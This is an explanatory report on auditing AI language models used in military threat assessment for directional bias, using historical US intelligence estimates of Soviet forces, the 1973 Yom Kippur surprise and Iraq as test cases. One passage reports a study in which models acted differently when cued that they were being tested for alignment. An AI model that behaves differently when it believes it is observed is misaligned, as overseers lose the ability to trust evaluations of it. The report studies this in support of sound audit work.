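# Auditing AI threat assessments for directional bias with the record of past intelligence estimates

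## What directional bias in a threat assessment is

A threat assessment is a judgment of what an adversary can do, how ready it is to do it, or whether it intends to. Intelligence agencies and military staffs write these judgments so that governments can decide what to buy, where to send forces and when to raise the alarm. Some answer a single question, such as whether a neighbour's military exercise is cover for an invasion. Others survey the full range of threats, as the US intelligence agencies do in their unclassified Annual Threat Assessment. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* says that almost every year critics call that document too vague, too cautious or not alarmist enough.

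Directional bias in threat assessments is a tendency to overstate threats on average, or to understate them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use AI language models for part of their threat assessment work, and a biased model could pass its bias on to every assessment it helps write. Whether anyone would notice depends on how clear it is what each assessment judged, what counts as an error, and whether the truth ever comes out, which are problems that predate AI.

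### Capability, readiness and intent

Capability is the forces an adversary has, readiness is how well and how soon they could fight, and intent is whether its leaders mean to use them. An adversary might have 1,000 tanks, crews and fuel for 300, and no plan to send any across the border. Analysts can count the tanks in satellite images. Exercises partly reveal the state of its crews, fuel, spare parts and morale, but only a war reveals it fully. Only a few people may know the adversary's intent, and they could change it overnight.

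Lin (2012), in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, divides the task a little differently, into how much harm an attack would do, whether a particular adversary could carry it out, and how likely that adversary is to try. Lin writes that judgments of intent are usually less reliable than judgments of capability, especially when a capability takes years to build and so can be noticed early.

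Judgments of capability and judgments of intent tend towards the worst case for different reasons. Analysts who look only at capability leave out the adversary's skill, and so assume that the adversary will make no mistakes. Lin's example is cyber conflict, where there is almost no hard information about weapons. Analysts there are likely to picture an opponent with every weapon it could possibly have, all working perfectly, against their own defences performing at their average. If the two sides are evenly matched, this method will always rate the adversary as stronger, even when the analysts are neither frightened nor dishonest. The bias in judging intent is more psychological. Lin cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that Cold War analysts were often unusually sensitive to signs of the outcome they feared.

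The same assessor can be biased in opposite directions on different kinds of judgment, for example by overestimating an enemy's readiness and underestimating its intent to attack. An auditor who pools the two kinds may find that the errors cancel out and wrongly conclude that the assessor is unbiased.

### Lean, scatter and overconfidence

Checking any of this requires ground truth, which is the fact, established later, that an assessment can be compared with. Suppose an auditor knows how many brigades each of four adversaries could really have sent into battle within a month, and uses those numbers to compare two assessors.

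| Adversary | True number | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 35 | 41 | 29 |
| Third | 12 | 17 | 17 |
| Fourth | 28 | 31 | 25 |
| Total | 95 | 113 | 95 |

Both assessors miss by 4, 6, 5 and 3 brigades, an average error of 4.5. But A's misses are all too high, which gives A a lean of 4.5 brigades towards threat, while B's misses cancel and leave B with no lean at all, only scatter. A government that sized its army to face all four adversaries together would plan against 18 brigades too many if it listened to A. (Four cases would not convict A of anything. An assessor with no lean, whose errors fall either way like a coin, would put all four on the same side one time in eight.)

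Averaging more people's forecasts is good at reducing scatter (noise) but does not necessarily reduce lean (bias), according to the research summarized in *Collected Notes on Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling* (2023). Ten more assessors like B would bring the average closer to the truth, but ten more like A would agree with A, so the lean would remain. For this reason, *Partial Information Framework* (2015) treats removing bias as a separate step to finish before combining the forecasts.

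Ordinary accuracy scores can also hide directional bias. Forecasters who give probabilities are often graded on calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, point out that the usual calibration measure adds up the sizes of errors and ignores their signs, so a language model with a calibration error of 5 could be uniformly optimistic, uniformly pessimistic or neither.

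Overconfidence is different from directional bias. An assessor who gives a 90% chance to a set of events of which 70% happen, and a 10% chance to an equally large set of which 30% happen, is far too confident in both directions. But the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50%, so the assessor has no directional bias. An assessor who gives a 50% chance to events that happen 30% of the time makes no confident forecasts but still leans 20 points towards threat.

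For yes-or-no judgments, erring equally in both directions can mean having equal error rates or making equal numbers of errors. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), a study of models that classify violent events in West Africa, uses error rates. It defines net bias as how often a model reports harm to civilians where there was a battle, minus how often it misses attacks on civilians, and it counts the errors as neutral when the two rates match. That rule can mislead when applied to warnings of attack. Suppose 10 of 100 crises end in an attack, and an assessor misjudges 20% of the crises that do and 20% of those that don't. The assessor misses 2 attacks and raises 18 false alarms, giving 26 warnings in total for 10 attacks. When an event is rare, as most attacks are, equal error rates produce more warnings than events. In this report, directional bias therefore means the difference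 between the average forecast and the average outcome.

### Four ways the truth fails an auditor

All of these calculations depend on learning the truth, which often happens late. Much of the detail about Soviet forces could be checked only in the Soviet Union's last years and after its collapse, when many of the people who had estimated those forces had long since left the job. A bias discovered after thirty years, though useful to historians, is of little use to the minister who relied on the estimates or to anyone deciding whether to keep a piece of software.

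Sometimes the evidence needed to check an assessment never arrives. If an army never fights, for example, analysts can't find out how well it would have fought. Intelligence writers distinguish secrets, which someone knows and a spy could steal, from mysteries, such as how a leader would react to an ultimatum that is never sent. Many judgments of intent are about mysteries, so no archive contains the answers needed to check them.

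People may also keep disputing what happened after the truth is known. Even the answer to a simple question, such as whether an event happened, depends on when one stops looking. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which put questions about an unfolding war to language models, gave every question at least a week to resolve, and notes that a shorter or longer window could change how some events are labelled. The records can also be biased. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, checked forecasts against ACLED, a widely used database of political violence, and notes that it systematically under-counts events in countries with little press access. An assessor who correctly judged the level of violence in such a country would appear to have overestimated it when checked against ACLED.

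An assessment can change the outcome it is later judged against. Intelligence staff conclude that an attack is coming, their own side mobilises, and the adversary sees this and calls the attack off. The warning then looks like a false alarm. The term for this in US joint doctrine, which Lin cites, is the paradox of warning. Suppose an agency issues ten sound warnings and mobilisation deters six of the attacks. The record will show four hits and six false alarms, so by a simple count the agency will appear strongly biased towards overstating threats, even though it made no mistakes.

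*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a stylised epidemic to show how a forecast can affect its own accuracy, and the same logic applies directly to threat assessments. If defenders mobilise whenever the stated chance of attack is above 50%, and mobilisation always deters, then no attack follows a forecast of 80%, but one does follow a forecast of 20%. No number the assessor could give will turn out right. The assessor can avoid this problem by forecasting that an attack will come if the defenders stay put and will not come if they mobilise. This conditional forecast is correct and remains so after it is stated.

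Conditional forecasts only partly solve the auditor's problem, because only one of the two conditions occurs and the forecast for the other stays unchecked. Boeken and colleagues also prove that the standard scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts when the forecaster cannot affect the event, generally stop doing so when the forecaster can, even if the forecasts are conditional. Still, an agency that writes "if we do nothing" next to its probability gives an auditor far more usable information than one that does not.

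The same loop can bias a model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hospital models that predict which patients will need to come back. If staff act on the predictions and the patients do well, a model retrained on those outcomes will underestimate the risk for the next patient who gets no help. A model retrained on a history of deterred attacks could similarly learn that massed troops are mostly harmless. The loop can also run the other way, since a mobilisation prompted by a mistaken warning may frighten an adversary into striking first, which makes the warning look correct.

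### When the lean is intended

This section has so far treated directional bias as a mistake, but some people would defend it. Lin writes that many analysts believe they have an obligation to present the worst case so that policymakers know the outer limits of the harm. Defenders could also argue that if a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, it is better to err on the high side.

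A planner can justify caution without anyone exaggerating the probability of an attack. Suppose an attack on an unprepared country would cost it 100 units, and a precaution costing 5 units would prevent the whole loss. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of attack is above 5%, because the expected loss is then more than 5 units. (In general, the threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.) If the honest estimate is 10%, the expected loss is 10 units, so the country should take the precaution even though there is a 90% chance that no attack will come.

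Suppose that the analyst, wanting to be safe, reports 40%. The decision about this precaution doesn't change. But other officials reading the same assessment are considering a measure that costs 30 units and would prevent a separate loss of 100 from the same attack. At 10% it saves 10 on average, so they should turn it down. At 40% it appears to save 40, so they buy it and spend 30 to save what is really an average of 10. Exaggeration can also lead officials to buy the cheaper precaution when they shouldn't. If the honest figure is 2% and the analyst reports 10%, the country spends 5 to save 2 on average. The threshold for acting is already low because a missed attack would cause such a large loss, so raising the probability for the same reason counts that loss twice.

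This follows an old division of labour. In CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, the intelligence officer sets out what the enemy can do and, where the information allows, the relative probability of each course of action. The commander decides how much to risk on those probabilities.

A fair objection is that leaders do not do sums like these, so a biased estimate can be rational for the person who reports it. Lin observes that policymakers tend to regard an assessment that admits a lot of uncertainty as useless. An analyst whose minister ignores everything under 50% may feel that reporting 60% is the only way to get a sensible precaution approved. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) formally models a related case, in which a decision-maker reacts to the forecast and the reaction changes the outcome. A forecaster who wants the smallest squared error then does best with a systematically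 biased forecast, because steering the reaction makes the outcome less volatile.

However, padding an estimate seems to work only on a single reader with a known habit. Other readers take the figure at face value, or learn about the padding and start to subtract. The warning that an estimate is a worst case can also get lost. The British review of intelligence on Iraqi weapons, as quoted in a press report archived by Global Policy Forum, warned of over-cautious or worst-case estimates, "shorn of their caveats", becoming the prevailing wisdom. Overstating a threat can also lead to waste. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967, after satellites had replaced guesses about enemy missile numbers, that "we were building things that we didn't need to build".

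An auditor therefore has to find out whether each figure was meant as a best estimate or a worst case. A figure labelled as a worst case is not an error, and scoring it as a best estimate would produce a false finding of bias. If the figure has no label, nobody can tell whether it reflects deliberate caution or bias.

### How a language model could acquire a lean

A language model is an AI system that can write answers and assessments. It first learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developer then trains it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and give replies that people approve of. A user then enters a request, often with documents attached. Directional bias could enter at any of these stages.

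The press writes about some wars constantly and others hardly at all. This imbalance in the training text is an obvious possible cause of directional bias, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Nemkova gave two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, only the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths from fighting would rise more than 30% above their recent level. Both models predicted escalation too often for seven countries whose conflicts get little English-language coverage. Llama predicted it in all 210 cases and GPT-4o in about 145, according to an estimate from its published error rates, but it occurred in only 53. For four heavily covered countries, the models erred in opposite directions. Llama again predicted escalation too often, while GPT-4o never predicted it in 120 cases and missed all five escalations that occurred, including Israel in October 2023.

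An agency could also train a model on its own files. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by two British intelligence bodies, suggests that such a model might repeat historical assessments instead of assessing present circumstances, and so put the threat too high or too low. The study offers this as an illustration and did not measure it, but it is plausible because the model would inherit whatever bias the earlier analysts had.

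Training on human approval can also introduce directional bias. If raters prefer answers that match their own view of an adversary, the model learns to supply that view, and Hughes and colleagues warn of a self-confirming loop of human feedback. The best measurements come from outside the military. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after this later stage of training, asking each for the chance that some everyday venture would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The training lowered their bias score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by as much as 41 points.

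Their reading of a higher score as optimism is doubtful, because the score rises whenever the two answers add up to more than 100%, which alone does not show which answer was too high. The comparison does establish that later training shifts a model's probabilities systematically, and differently from one family to another. Human approval is only one part of that training. Another is the reward a developer picks when training a model to forecast. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that some rewards improved forecasts mainly by reducing bias and others mainly by adding information.

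The wording of a request can also affect a model's answers. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that all 20 models became less willing to start a war when given an explicit cue that they were being tested for alignment, roughly whether their behaviour fits human values. Starting a war is different from estimating an enemy's strength, but the result should still concern anyone planning an audit, because a model that is told it is being tested may show a lean that it does not show in use. The language in which a question is asked can matter too. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that it was the main influence on answers to basic factual questions, and that answers on military topics were especially variable.

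Finally, a model's assessment may take on the tone of its sources, such as an alarmed ally or a complacent embassy. Better sources do not reliably correct an existing bias. When Nemkova added three months of figures on violent events to each request, GPT-4o caught three of the five escalations it had missed in the heavily covered countries, but both models' overall scores fell. Hughes and colleagues describe a slower danger, in which a biased model influences what an agency collects next, and the new material makes the model more confident in its biased assessments.

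These influences can push a single model in opposite directions, so knowing how a developer built it does not reveal which way it is biased. The bias has to be measured, which is difficult for the same reasons that bias in human assessors has always been hard to detect. Outcomes may be late, missing or disputed, and an assessment can change the outcome it predicts. What evidence could show the direction and size of an assessor's bias early enough for anyone to correct it?

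## Estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles compared with later counts

Soviet bombers and missiles are the best case for an auditor because they could eventually be counted. From 1950, the US intelligence agencies jointly wrote National Intelligence Estimates, many of which forecast how many of a given weapon the Soviet Union would have by a stated year. An agency that disagreed could put its own figure in a footnote. Satellites, arms treaties and, much later, Soviet archives provided counts to compare with the forecasts. Most of the forecasts below come from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, an essay published by the CIA that goes through the estimates year by year.

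### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air show on 13 July 1955, American air attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet bomber that seemed able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that describes how analysts turned this into a forecast. They worked out the Moscow factory's floor space using German aerial photographs from the Second World War, assumed two shifts of workers who would speed up with practice, and added a second factory that they expected the Soviets to build. This gave about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. The figure looked right because American targeting studies had separately concluded that the Soviets would need about 500 to hit everything analysts believed they wanted to hit.

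Garthoff puts the forecasts of 1955 to 1957 higher, at 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers for in-flight refueling. The tanker forecasts were even further off. In 1954 the agencies expected 850 tankers by 1959, but the Soviets acquired about 70.

A group of CIA economists found the error from the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. They saw planes whose numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never one ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force forecast assumed batches of ten. Air Force officers replied, reasonably enough, that the sample was small and that everything else they knew pointed the other way. Photographs of aircraft factories from the U-2, a high-flying spy plane, helped the CIA's case, and by 1958 the agencies had given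 up the high figures. (Some analysts later suspected that the same planes had flown past the attachés twice, but nobody has confirmed it.)

By contrast, the agencies underestimated the number of medium bombers, which could reach Europe and Asia but not easily the United States. Between 1954 and early 1957 they expected that force to level off at about 700 aircraft, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. An auditor who checked only the total number of bombers would have found almost nothing wrong, because the agencies forecast about 1,450 heavy and medium bombers together and the Soviets built roughly 1,550.

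### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Until then the agencies had expected the first working Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In December 1957 they forecast 100 by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had four in 1961.

Kaplan's chapter attributes the figure of 500 to an assumption the Air Force carried over from its bomber forecast. The Air Force had believed that the Soviets wanted a force of that size to attack the United States, and when the bombers failed to appear, it applied the same number to missiles.

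Over the next few years the agencies disagreed openly. The forecasts below are their estimates of how many ICBM launchers the Soviets would have by mid-1963. The later count for that date was 91.

| Estimate issued | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | no separate figure |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |

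Every figure is too high, even the Army and Navy's lowest, so averaging the agencies' forecasts would not have removed the lean.

The order of the columns probably reflects budget interests in part. Bird and Bird point out that the most exaggerated figures came from the Air Force, whose budget stood to gain from a large Soviet missile force. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for funds and had little reason to exaggerate that force, so being closest to the truth doesn't prove that they judged the evidence best. The Air Force itself justified its higher numbers by its view of Soviet intent. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, argued that the Soviets wanted decisive military superiority, whereas most of the other agencies thought they wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and to strike first if one seemed imminent.

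The dispute was hard to settle because ruling out undiscovered missile bases required looking at every place where one could be. The U-2 had photographed only part of the country, President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months during the dispute, and the Soviets ended them for good by shooting down a plane on 1 May 1960. That spring a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that a force on the forecast scale would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find them. The Air Force took the failure to find sites and workers to mean that the search was missing things.

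In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet officer spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Premier Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. This was still too high, because the Soviets had judged their first ICBM too clumsy to deploy widely and had decided to wait for a better one. The missile was huge, and its fuel could not stay in it for long.

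During the same years the agencies badly underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In February 1960, when they forecast 350 to 450 ICBMs, they also forecast that the Soviets would stop at 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets had 709 by mid-1964. Garthoff blames a habit of assuming that Soviet planners shared American priorities. Analysts in Washington called Europe and Asia "peripheral" theatres, but American nuclear forces were stationed there, close to Soviet borders. The estimates therefore understated the missile threat to West Germany while overstating the threat to the United States several times over.

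### Forecasts that were too low

Once satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, the agencies counted existing ICBMs well, but their forecasts of future numbers were still poor and were now too low. In 1963 they forecast 400 to 700 launchers by 1969, when there were 858. In 1964 they forecast the same range for mid-1970, when there were 1,371. In 1965 they forecast 500 to 1,000 for mid-1975, and in 1966, 800 to 1,200 for mid-1976. The actual number in both mid-1975 and mid-1976 was 1,601, the level at which an arms treaty had frozen the force.

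The Air Force again gave the highest estimate. Its 1964 dissent forecast 600 to 900 for 1970, which was closer than any other forecast but still far too low. The Air Force had stayed at the high end of the range throughout, yet it went from being the most wrong in 1960 to the least wrong in 1964 because the group as a whole had gone from overestimating to underestimating.

Garthoff traces the low forecasts to an explicit assumption that the Soviets wanted "a satisfactory deterrent" and that a few hundred protected missiles would provide one. He finds this assumption hard to understand, since the United States also said it wanted only to deter, yet had already chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs.

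*The Evolution of Soviet Strategic Arms, 1945-1972* (Gorton, 1980) argues that at a Communist Party congress in 1966, after earlier preparations, Soviet leaders appear to have made a conscious decision to match the United States. If so, part of what the estimators of 1963 and 1964 got wrong was a decision that Soviet leaders had not yet made, so spies could not have discovered it. This excuse is weaker for the estimates of 1966 to 1968, which were also low.

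The earlier alarms may also have helped make the later forecasts wrong. Gorton writes that fear of the two gaps led the United States to build a bomber and missile force so large that the Soviet Union faced a real gap of its own. The Soviet build-up of the late 1960s would then be partly a response to American overestimates. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, reject the general claim that American programmes drove Soviet ones. They quote Harold Brown, defence secretary in the late 1970s, who said of the Soviets that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build", and they cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon that attributed the growth in Soviet numbers mainly to the needs of the Soviet arms industry. This dispute affects whether the estimators could have done better, but the direction of error in their published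 figures is the same either way.

In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared official American predictions with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed, and concluded that officials had consistently underestimated those forces. A former special assistant to President Eisenhower, who blamed the arms race on inflated estimates, replied in The New York Review of Books that the previous twenty years showed the opposite. His two objections apply to any audit of this kind. The first was that Wohlstetter's conclusion did not fit the longer record, which included the missile gap and a series of false alarms about Soviet missile defences. The second concerned how to read a range. Official projections usually gave a probable case and a worst case, and the threat had seldom exceeded the worst case.

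The second objection fails for the ICBM forecasts of the mid-1960s. The estimates of 1963 to 1966 contain six long-range forecasts that can be checked against Garthoff's figures, and the Soviet force exceeded the top of the forecast range in all six cases. The critic conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated Soviet silo construction in those years.

He was right about the choice of period, but that choice can support either case. Every ICBM forecast from 1957 to 1961 was too high, while every long-range forecast of ICBMs from 1963 to 1968 was too low. The choice of weapon matters just as much. In the late 1960s, while the agencies were underestimating ICBMs, they described a possible Soviet network of up to 7,000 launchers for anti-missile missiles. A treaty then limited each side to a small number, which for the Soviets was no more than 100 from 1974. That forecast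 can't be scored fairly, since it described a possibility and the treaty ruled it out, but it shows how easily each camp could find a weapon to support its case.

Six misses out of six are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all six forecasts rested on the same belief about what the Soviets wanted. They are closer to one repeated mistake than to six independent ones. By 1970 the estimators had responded to these misses by widening their range to between 1,350 and 2,100 launchers. That range contained the correct number, but Garthoff considers it too broad to have been of much use.

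Later counts differ by source. A table compiled from Soviet documents lists 1,264 Soviet ICBMs for 1975, but it leaves out the older types. The treaty level was 1,601. Both numbers are higher than the top of the 1965 forecast.

### The accuracy of Soviet missiles

That table comes from *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), which is mainly about the accuracy of Soviet missiles, something satellites could not photograph. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to fit its ICBMs with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. If those warheads were accurate enough, a surprise attack could destroy most of the roughly 1,000 American missiles in their silos. The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land, so a missile with a smaller radius is more dangerous.

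In 1974 the American agencies agreed that the new Soviet missiles were accurate to about 470 metres at best. After 1976, when an outside panel called Team B attacked the official estimates as complacent, the agencies generally assumed about 400 metres. According to the papers of the Soviet defence official Vitalii Kataev, which are now at Stanford, the actual figure was between 650 and 700 metres.

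A second mistake had larger consequences. In October 1977 the Soviets began testing improved versions of the same missiles. American analysts were expecting a more accurate generation in the early to mid-1980s, and they apparently decided that it had arrived early. They credited the improved missiles with the accuracy they expected of that generation, 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners, using their own test results, put it at 350 to 400 metres. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles accurate to 220 metres until 1983, and it deployed them in 1988.

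Under the standard formula, a warhead's power against a hardened silo rises with the inverse square of its miss distance, so rating a missile at 250 metres instead of 375 more than doubles its estimated power. In 1978 the agencies projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the American silo-based missiles would survive an attack with two warheads per silo. In 1981 they reported that the Soviets could already expect to destroy 75 to 80% of those missiles. Podvig recalculated the figures from Soviet data and found that the real force barely reached the 75 to 80% level in 1991.

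His reconstruction depends heavily on one collection of papers, and missiles might have performed differently in a war than on a test range. Still, the papers are internal working documents, so they are much better evidence than Soviet public statements. For the improved missiles, they include the miss distances of individual warheads in one series of flight tests.

The CIA had tried to audit the same judgments much earlier. In a February 1976 review, which Garthoff reprints, its analysts examined ten years of forecasts about the threat to American silos. They concluded that the agencies had expected high accuracy too soon but had expected too few warheads and too little lifting power, so the forecasts had overestimated one part of the threat and underestimated two others. The reviewers noted that the accuracy finding held only if the 1976 estimates were correct. According to the Soviet papers,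 those estimates were also too high, so the reviewers were comparing an old overestimate with a newer one, and the true error was larger than the one they found.

A second internal review, from 1989, checked forecasts of when new weapons would enter service. Of 17 systems that the agencies had forecast since 1970, 10 arrived later than predicted, 6 on time and 1 early. If each of the 11 misses had been equally likely to be early or late, a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 1 would occur about once in 85 tries. The result is less striking than that because the reviewers found that some delays had a common cause, such as arms control limits that led the Soviets to slow several programmes.

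The reviewers also found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviets would replace old weapons with new ones, even in its low projections. Yet the mid-1970s forecasts of the total number of warheads were about right. The agencies had expected too many new missiles but only about half as many warheads per submarine missile as the Soviets fitted, and the two errors cancelled out.

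### The errors side by side

The table below compares these forecasts by signed error, which is the forecast minus the later figure, as a percentage of the later figure. The calculation uses the midpoint of any range. A positive error means the forecast overstated the threat. Because a smaller miss distance means a more threatening missile, errors in accuracy forecasts are calculated from the inverse of that distance. The last column gives the time from the forecast until outsiders could know the true figure.

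| Forecast made | Subject | Forecast | Later figure | Signed error | Years to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | Heavy bombers, about 1960 | 700–800 | 150 | +400% | 1–3 |
| 1954–57 | Medium bombers, from 1958 | 700 | over 1,400 | −50% or worse | 3–6 |
| Feb 1960 | ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 | +4,150% | under 2 |
| Feb 1960 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 | +340% | 3 |
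| Feb 1960 | Medium- and intermediate-range launchers, from mid-1961 | 250 | 709 | −65% | 4 |
| Oct 1963 | ICBM launchers, 1969 | 400–700 | 858 | −36% | 6 |
| Oct 1964 | ICBM launchers, mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 | −60% | 6 |
| Oct 1965 | ICBM launchers, mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 | −53% | 10 |
| 1975 | Share of missiles and bombers replaced by 1985 | over 90% | under 60% | +50% or more | 10 |
| After 1976 | Accuracy of first multiple-warhead ICBMs | 400 m | 650–700 m | +69% | about 30 |
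| Late 1970s | Accuracy of improved versions | 220–280 m | 350–400 m | +50% | about 30 |

Six of the eleven estimates are too high and five are too low. The average error is about +436%, but most of that comes from the forecast for mid-1961, when the true number was only four. Without that forecast, the average falls to roughly +65%.

Percentages also treat the two directions unequally, because a forecast can be too high by any amount but never more than 100% too low. A forecast of double the truth has an error of +100% and a forecast of half the truth has an error of −50%, so an assessor who made one of each would appear to lean 25% towards threat. Taking the geometric mean of the ratios of forecast to truth avoids this problem. For the eleven forecasts, that mean is 1.5. Excluding mid-1961 again, it is 1.06, which is almost no bias.

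None of these averages describes how the agencies behaved. In the 1950s they overestimated weapons that could reach the United States and underestimated those aimed at Europe and Asia. They then underestimated the growth of the ICBM force in the 1960s, and overestimated accuracy and the pace of replacement in the 1970s. Whether American intelligence appears to have inflated the Soviet threat therefore depends on which rows one chooses. An auditor should keep a separate score for each quantity and period, because an average across them is likely to mean very little.

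Most of the errors arose where analysts had no evidence about Soviet plans and relied instead on a belief about what the Soviet Union needed. They forecast too many bombers because they believed it needed 500 to attack the United States, and too few missiles because they believed a few hundred were enough to deter the Americans. This suggests that an auditor can learn more from asking which assumption a number was based on than from asking which agency produced it.

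Some errors also took much longer to discover than others. Satellites exposed mistakes about launchers within a few years of the forecast, or as soon as the target date arrived. Mistakes about missile accuracy lasted about three decades, until well after the Soviet Union dissolved. By then the United States had spent heavily on new missiles, partly in response.

There was some warning of bias before the final count. Between February 1960 and March 1963 the agencies raised their ceiling for medium- and intermediate-range launchers four times in a row, from 250 to as many as 300, then 450, 650 and 750. Forecasters who use their evidence well should be surprised in both directions, so a run of corrections in one direction is a reason to suspect bias, even if each looks sensible, as these did. Four in a row is still thin evidence on its own. In 1989 the CIA's reviewers recommended that the agencies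 check each new projection against all those of the previous ten years, because comparing it only with the previous year's could hide this kind of drift.

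## Estimates of hidden weapons, surprise attack and fighting quality

Satellites let intelligence agencies count Soviet missile launchers, but they cannot photograph a decision to attack, a weapons programme that may not exist, or an army's willingness to fight. In most of the cases below, a war or an occupation showed whether the estimate was right, sometimes within days, and governments then held long inquiries into what had gone wrong. The cases are therefore unusually well documented, though no single case can establish a directional bias.

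### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. The research department of Israeli military intelligence was the only body in the country that assessed intelligence. The day before the attack, it still put the chance of war at "low probability" and even "lower than low", according to the interim report of the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war. At about 4:30 on the morning of the attack, fresh reports led the director of military intelligence, Major General Eliyahu Zeira, to warn that war would begin at 6 p.m. The attack came four hours earlier than he predicted, so the army had nine and a half hours to call up its reserves instead of the more than thirteen it expected.

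The commission blamed a belief that Israeli officers called "the conception", which held that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. Egypt did lack that air power, but its generals had planned a limited attack across the Suez Canal that did not require it, because anti-aircraft missiles would provide cover. Israeli analysts were right about Egypt's capability but wrong to infer from it that Egypt did not intend to attack. Because they assumed that Syria would not attack without Egypt, the same error led them to miss the Syrian attack, and an auditor who counts the two missed attacks as separate errors would be double-counting.

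The research department received warnings and could see both armies massing in unprecedented numbers, but it explained the Syrian troops as a defensive deployment and the Egyptian troops as an exercise like those of earlier years. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, citing declassified testimony, that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack. The Agranat Commission found that Zeira also held back extra collection measures that might have brought in important information. Because he was confident in the estimate, he missed evidence that could have corrected it.

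Zeira had assured commanders that he could always warn them in time for an orderly call-up of the reserves. The commission found no grounds for this assurance. Commanders had relied on it so fully that they had no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack.

It is less clear how wrong "low probability" was. If it meant 10%, an attack would hardly refute the forecast. But the chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, testified that "in our terminology slim chances mean 'will not happen'", according to the Israeli news site Ynetnews. Elazar himself thought the chance was low but the highest since 1967, which is much harder to fault. To find out whether Zeira tended to underestimate threats, an auditor would also need a record of every time he gave the same answer and no war came.

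### Iraq underestimated, then overestimated

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. After Iraq's defeat in 1991 they discovered a large one. Iraq had been "much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected", a phrase quoted in the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. British assessors concluded that without the war Iraq could have built its first weapon by 1993, two years earlier than they had thought. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the 2003 war, the discovery led them to judge Iraq's potential on a worst-case basis.

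Analysts can start to judge a country's declarations against a worst-case estimate without noticing. In April 1991 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees assessments for ministers, wrote that Iraq might have up to 600 ballistic missiles left "but probably less", and labelled this a worst case. In May the committee was "confident" that Iraq had substantially under-reported its missiles. By January 1992 it had cut its estimate of hidden Scud missiles to about 100, and by 1997 UN inspectors had accounted for all but two of the Scuds that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. Anyone who had checked Iraq's declarations against the figure of 600 would have concluded that Iraq was lying about hundreds of missiles. That conclusion was easy to believe because Iraq was hiding documents and equipment in those years.

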